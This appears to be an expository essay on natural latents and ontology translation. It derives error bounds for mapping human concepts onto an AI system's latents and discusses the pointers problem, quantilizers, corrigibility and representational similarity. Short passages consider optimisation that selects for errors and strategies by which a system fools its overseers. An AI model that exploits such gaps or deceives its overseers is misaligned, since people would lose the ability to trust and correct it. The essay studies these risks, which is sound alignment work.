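Pairing off Alice's latents with Bob's probably also requires that no latent be superfluous. Suppose Alice's model has a latent for all 1,000 observables, and she stores a copy of it as a latent for the first 500. The original determines the copy, so the copy adds nothing to any conditioned score. It violates neither the reconstruction condition nor the independence condition, and its subset can be well separated from the others. But Bob has no reason to have a matching latent for those 500 observables.

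### Scenes without separate scales

Real scenes may fail to be well-separated because they contain structure at every size. Suppose the observables are the colours of points in a picture. A tree covers 1,000 of the points, and one large branch covers 400 of those. To remove the branch latent from the bound on Alice's tree latent, some group must contain no points from the branch, so it can contain at most 600 of the tree's points. If the group's points are enough to reveal the approximate shape of the tree, Alice's tree latent doesn't depend on Bob's branch latent. If not, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's tree and branch latents together determine Alice's tree latent. A twig that covers ten points wouldn't cause this problem.

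The number of points is also a crude measure of how much information a group gives. A hundred neighbouring points give less information about the outline of a tree than a hundred scattered ones. A more general definition replaces the count with a rule such as "every point of the tree lies within a certain distance of a point in the group". The argument for removing unwanted latents still works with such a rule, but the theory does not determine which rule to use.

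### Random walks and magnets

A random walk has structure at every scale and is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a walker starts at zero and moves one step up or down at each of 1,024 times, with equal probability. The observables are the walker's positions. One way to model them is to choose a cut point, such as time 512, and store the position at that time as the latent for the whole walk. Then choose a cut point in the stretch on either side, store the position there as the latent for that stretch, and keep dividing the stretches this way until every time has been a cut point.

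Given the position at a cut point, the walk before it is independent of the walk after it. The independence condition therefore holds exactly for any choice of cut points. But if Alice makes her first cut at time 512 and Bob makes his at time 500, their latents for the whole walk are different variables.

Bob eventually stores the position at time 512, but perhaps only as a latent for a very short stretch. The next table shows how well he can infer it from positions he stores for longer stretches.

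| Times at which Bob uses the position | Uncertainty about the position at time 512 (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 |
| 500 and 516 | 1.8 |
| 510 and 514 | 0.97 |
| 511 and 513 | 0.50 |

No single latent of Bob's corresponds to Alice's latent for a long stretch, but a few of his together nearly determine it. In general, each latent in one model depends on a few latents in the other, including some for slightly shorter stretches. The remaining uncertainty depends on how short those stretches may be. Eisenstat asks whether this few-to-one relation is the best possible result for a random walk, and which other models of the walk it covers.

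The Ising model near its critical temperature is a harder case. Large regions of aligned spins contain smaller regions that point the other way, and these contain even smaller ones. Physicists summarise such a system with averages over blocks of increasing size, a method called *renormalization*. The block averages resemble the latents of a condensation, and two physicists who draw their blocks differently are in the same position as Alice and Bob with their cut points. It is an open question whether a few averages from one scheme nearly determine each average from the other, with an error that stays bounded as the magnet grows.

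## What a remaining error means for defining an AI system's goals

A person who gives an AI system a goal is in Alice's position, and the system is in Bob's. The goal refers to things such as trees, money or other people's health, which are latents in the person's model of the world. The system needs to find whatever corresponds to those latents in its own model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

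In his opening example, an AI system shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Few of the pictures show any sign of it, so people rank that world about as highly as one without a genocide. If people rank a world lower because they see news pictures of mass graves, the system may learn only that they dislike such news. But they care about the killing itself, a latent variable that is hard to infer from the pictures.

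Natural latents offer a partial solution. Suppose two agents agree in their predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent that mediates between those parts. According to Wentworth and Lorell, a natural latent then gives the agent who uses it "robust translatability into the other agent's ontology". (An ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to model the world.) To locate a person's concept in an AI system's model, the argument needs three conditions:

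- The person and the system make the same predictions about at least two parts of the world.
- The system's latent mediates between those parts.
- Each part nearly determines the person's concept.

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds often share concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell also expect systems with limited bandwidth to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates.

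### From bits to error rates

Suppose that someone who knows the system's latent still has H bits of uncertainty about the person's concept. Their best guess of the concept is then wrong with probability at most H/2. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove this in two steps:

1. For a yes-or-no concept, let p be the probability of "yes" given some value of the system's latent. The best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p), which is never more than h(p)/2. Averaging over the values of the latent gives H/2.
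2. For a concept with more values, merge the likeliest value with one of the others. If the bound holds for the shorter list, applying the yes-or-no bound to the two merged values extends it to the full list.

In the example of the two batches of coin flips, Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee was 0.12 bits, which allows an error rate of up to 6%. The error rate reaches 6% if the latent determines the answer 88% of the time and leaves even odds otherwise. If the same uncertainty is spread evenly over all cases, the best guess is wrong only 1.6% of the time.

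*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists another bound on the error rate, 1 − 2^(−H), which is tighter when H is above 1 bit. It still gives little assurance when H is large. At 5 bits, it allows an error rate as high as 97%.

Rare conditions are a problem even when H is small. A condition that holds in 1% of situations has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so the system's latent could omit it completely and still satisfy a guarantee of 0.12 bits. A system that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time but would miss every situation in which the condition holds.

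### Steering towards unlikely states

These error rates are averages over the distribution that both agents expect before the system acts on its goal. Acting on the goal changes the distribution. If no state becomes more than r times as likely as before, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of r.

For example, a system might draw 1,000 plans from the usual distribution and carry out the one it ranks highest. No outcome then becomes more than 1,000 times as likely, so r is at most 1,000. A *quantilizer* is a proposed design that limits r directly by picking at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, so r is at most 1/q.

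The error rate can rise by the full factor r. Suppose the goal is a state that normally occurs 1% of the time. One value of the system's latent always accompanies this state, but also occurs in another 1% of situations that only resemble it. The remaining uncertainty is 0.02 bits, because the value occurs 2% of the time and the goal state is present in half of those cases. The overall error rate is 1%. If the system always brings about that value, with the two kinds of situation in their usual proportions, r is 50 and the system misses the goal half the time. If the situations that only resemble the goal are easier to produce, it could miss the goal every time.

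Steering has no such effect if the errors are unrelated to how the system ranks its plans. But if an error makes a plan look better than it is, the plan ranks higher, so choosing the top plan tends to select for such errors. A system that searches hard enough can also reach states that originally had almost no probability. The factor r is then so large that no guarantee remains unless the error is extremely small.

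### A goal with ten concepts

If a goal uses m concepts with at most H bits of uncertainty each, their combined uncertainty is at most mH bits. The chance of getting at least one of them wrong is therefore at most mH/2, and steering can raise this to rmH/2.

Suppose a system runs a building, and its goal refers to ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the air in each of ten rooms is safe. It draws 1,000 plans from the usual distribution and carries out the one it ranks highest. The table gives the maximum chance of error.

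| Uncertainty per concept (bits) | One concept, no steering | Ten concepts, no steering | Ten concepts, best of 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6% | 60% | No guarantee |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5% | No guarantee |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 0.000002 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep the chance of error below 1%, the uncertainty about each concept must be at most two millionths of a bit. This tightly limits the errors in earlier sections. If the concept is a deterministic substitute for a noisy latent, with C = 96, each stochastic error of the noisy latent can be at most about seven billionths of a bit. Even if every other error is zero, the bound for near-agreement requires the person's and the system's probabilities for any event involving the two observables to differ by no more than about four parts in 100 million.

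These figures describe the worst case, which the theorem does not rule out. The outcome may be better, because errors in different concepts may occur in the same situations, and few of them may occur in the situations the system steers toward.

### Clear clusters and arbitrary cutoffs

Some concepts can meet this standard easily. In *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025), Wentworth argues that most goals make sense only if some pattern exists in the world. His example is sorting objects into two kinds. If the objects form two clusters, the task is well defined, and a few ambiguous objects do no harm "so long as edge cases are relatively rare". If there is only one cluster, any cutoff is arbitrary and probably of little use for predicting the objects' other properties.

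The two kinds of concept need very different amounts of data. For the bag of two trick coins, n tosses leave at most 0.6^n bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. This follows from the inequality h(p) ≤ 2√(p(1−p)), since each toss multiplies the average of the right side by 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. The uncertainties left by two groups of 28 tosses each therefore total less than two millionths of a bit, which is enough for the ten-concept goal if the system's latent mediates exactly.

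If the coin could have any bias and the concept is whether it favours heads, the uncertainty shrinks only as one over the square root of the group size, so each group would need about 1.7 trillion flips. A continuous quantity without a cutoff can't meet the standard, because about half a bit per parameter remains however much data there is.

The hard cases in the second example are coins that are almost exactly fair, and a mistake about such a coin may not matter much. Entropy gives that mistake the same weight as a serious one, so the bound may be too pessimistic for concepts with cutoffs. However, borderline cases may be the easiest way to satisfy a goal, and steering toward that goal would then make them common.

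### Computing the translation

These bounds assume unlimited computing power for making the best guess. In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner object that information theory does not account for how a mind encodes its concepts. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the system's latent were the person's concept scrambled by such a function, the remaining uncertainty would be zero bits, but nobody could recover the concept from the latent in practice. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

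There is a way around the problem if the system can generate observables from its latent and a single observable determines the concept:

1. Use the system's model to generate a version of X1 from its latent, such as a picture of one part of a scene.
2. Ask the person to judge the concept from the picture.

The person's answer is then a random draw from the distribution of the concept given the system's latent. A result by Cover and Hart, restated by Sason and Verdú, implies that such a draw is wrong at most twice as often as the best guess. The error rate is therefore at most H, or 12% when H is 0.12 bits. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer lowers the error rate towards that of the best guess.

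Wentworth's example of ranking possible worlds also uses pictures, but a single picture rarely shows whether a genocide is taking place. This information therefore fails the redundancy condition, and people's judgements of the pictures are a poor guide to what they care about.

### Whether real concepts meet the conditions

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI risk, to whether AI systems will share human concepts. He thinks Yudkowsky expects their concepts to be alien "at least in the places which matter". Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system, but expects less overlap for concepts tied to actions, and least for concepts that involve facts about the system itself, such as "easy to understand". The theorem is compatible with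 this view. How easy something is to understand depends on the mind trying to understand it, so a system can predict its environment well without having the person's version of the concept.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar theory, made two criticisms of Wentworth's earlier work that bear on this proposal. He objected that a central theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, while the world contains finitely many windows. The theorem for two observables resolves this objection. He also argued that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which of them it used.

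The mediator theorem answers the second criticism for widely repeated features, because omitting one adds a lot to the mediation error. But a system with a total mediation error of 5 bits could omit a one-bit feature that only six observables share. For features that appear in only a few places, training could still determine which ones the system represents.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the results depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either one reveals which side both are on. Physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles, and these two variables may share no information. Wentworth replied that physical space gives a preferred way to divide the world into local patches. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not fully convinced, since the centre of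 mass seems a reasonable variable.

A more basic problem is that people care about things typical sensors do not come close to determining. *The Pointers Problem* gives the examples of whether a smile is genuine and whether someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. If 5% of smiles are forced and cameras cannot detect the difference, adding cameras still leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether a given smile is genuine. A system can then predict every camera image perfectly without representing the difference.

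The observables can also be states that nobody measures, rather than sensor readings. In Wentworth and Lorell's gas example, they are the detailed states of chunks of gas. Similarly, they could be the states of several parts of a person's brain, each of which might reveal whether a smile is genuine. But the theorem would then require a human and the AI system to make the same predictions about those brain states, and most people make no such predictions.

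Even a successful translation may not last. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a system directed at one of its own concepts would probably do the right things for a while, but that the concept could generalise in several ways as the system learned more. Wentworth's sorting example suggests a partial answer. If a gold doughnut turns up among the objects, the two original clusters still exist, and the old objects keep their labels. But neither the clusters nor the theorem determines how a goal stated in terms of those clusters should apply to the doughnut, because the theorem covers only the observables on which both agents already agree.

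### Goals that tolerate some error

These problems are most serious for a system that pursues a fixed goal as hard as it can. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that safety does not require such systems. He accepts that even small flaws in a system's motivations could be a problem if it pursues long-term goals to the extreme. But he thinks people need not build AI systems whose goals they would be happy to see "optimized extremely hard", and that the systems that matter most for now have intermediate capabilities.

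If a goal uses one concept and r is at most 10, the bound guarantees a chance of error below 1% as long as the uncertainty is no more than 0.002 bits. That is 1,000 times the limit for the ten-concept goal.

A system could also ask a person when it is unsure. Hellman and Raviv analyse a rule that withholds an answer whenever the probability of the best guess is below a threshold. For a yes-or-no concept with 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average and a threshold of 90%, the system gives a wrong answer at most 2.6% of the time, compared with at most 6% if it always answers. It asks for help at most 26% of the time, because each case where it asks has at least 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Steering can still raise both rates by a factor of r. The rule also requires accurate probabilities for the person's concept. The system's own model doesn't contain that concept, so the system would have to learn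 these probabilities from examples that people have labelled.

Another possibility is to aim first for *corrigibility*, which roughly means that a system helps people oversee and correct it. Wentworth describes a version from Paul Christiano, who conjectures that the strategies people approve of fall into two separate clusters, those that do what people want and those that fool them. If so, the clusters could be as easy to tell apart as trick coins. But a strategy that fools people produces results that look right, so the observables must include something the deception does not affect.

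### Whether trained models share representations

Most experiments on shared concepts compare the internal representations of trained networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* considers models that assign a vector to each input and each possible output, then score each input-output pair by multiplying its two vectors. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such models make identical predictions and their vectors span the whole space, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

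The proof that nearly identical predictions are not enough starts with a model whose input vectors form clusters, one near each output vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with each output vector moved along with its cluster. When the output vectors are long enough, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same output for every input, so the relative entropy between their predictions is tiny. But no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

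A stricter measure of closeness, based on how the log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, does guarantee similar representations. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. The bound depends on the size of the representation but not on the width of the network's other layers. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

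None of these results measures mediation or redundancy error. They test whether a linear transformation relates two representations, while the natural-latents theorems concern whether one latent determines another by any function, linear or not. The two tests can give opposite results. In the construction with rearranged clusters, if each cluster moves as a rigid block, either model's vector for an input determines the other's exactly, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions even though the representations are very different by the linear test. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also concerns linear similarity.

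In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that there had been no major empirical tests of natural abstractions after more than three years of work. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors only for a coin-flip example. Wentworth has also said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably confused about it.

A direct test would choose two parts of the data, such as two halves of an image. It would measure how well each part reveals a human concept and how much dependence between the parts the network's latent leaves unexplained. It could also compare the translation with people's judgements. For the ten-concept goal, the translation of each concept must be wrong in at most one in a million ordinary cases. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million labelled cases with no errors.
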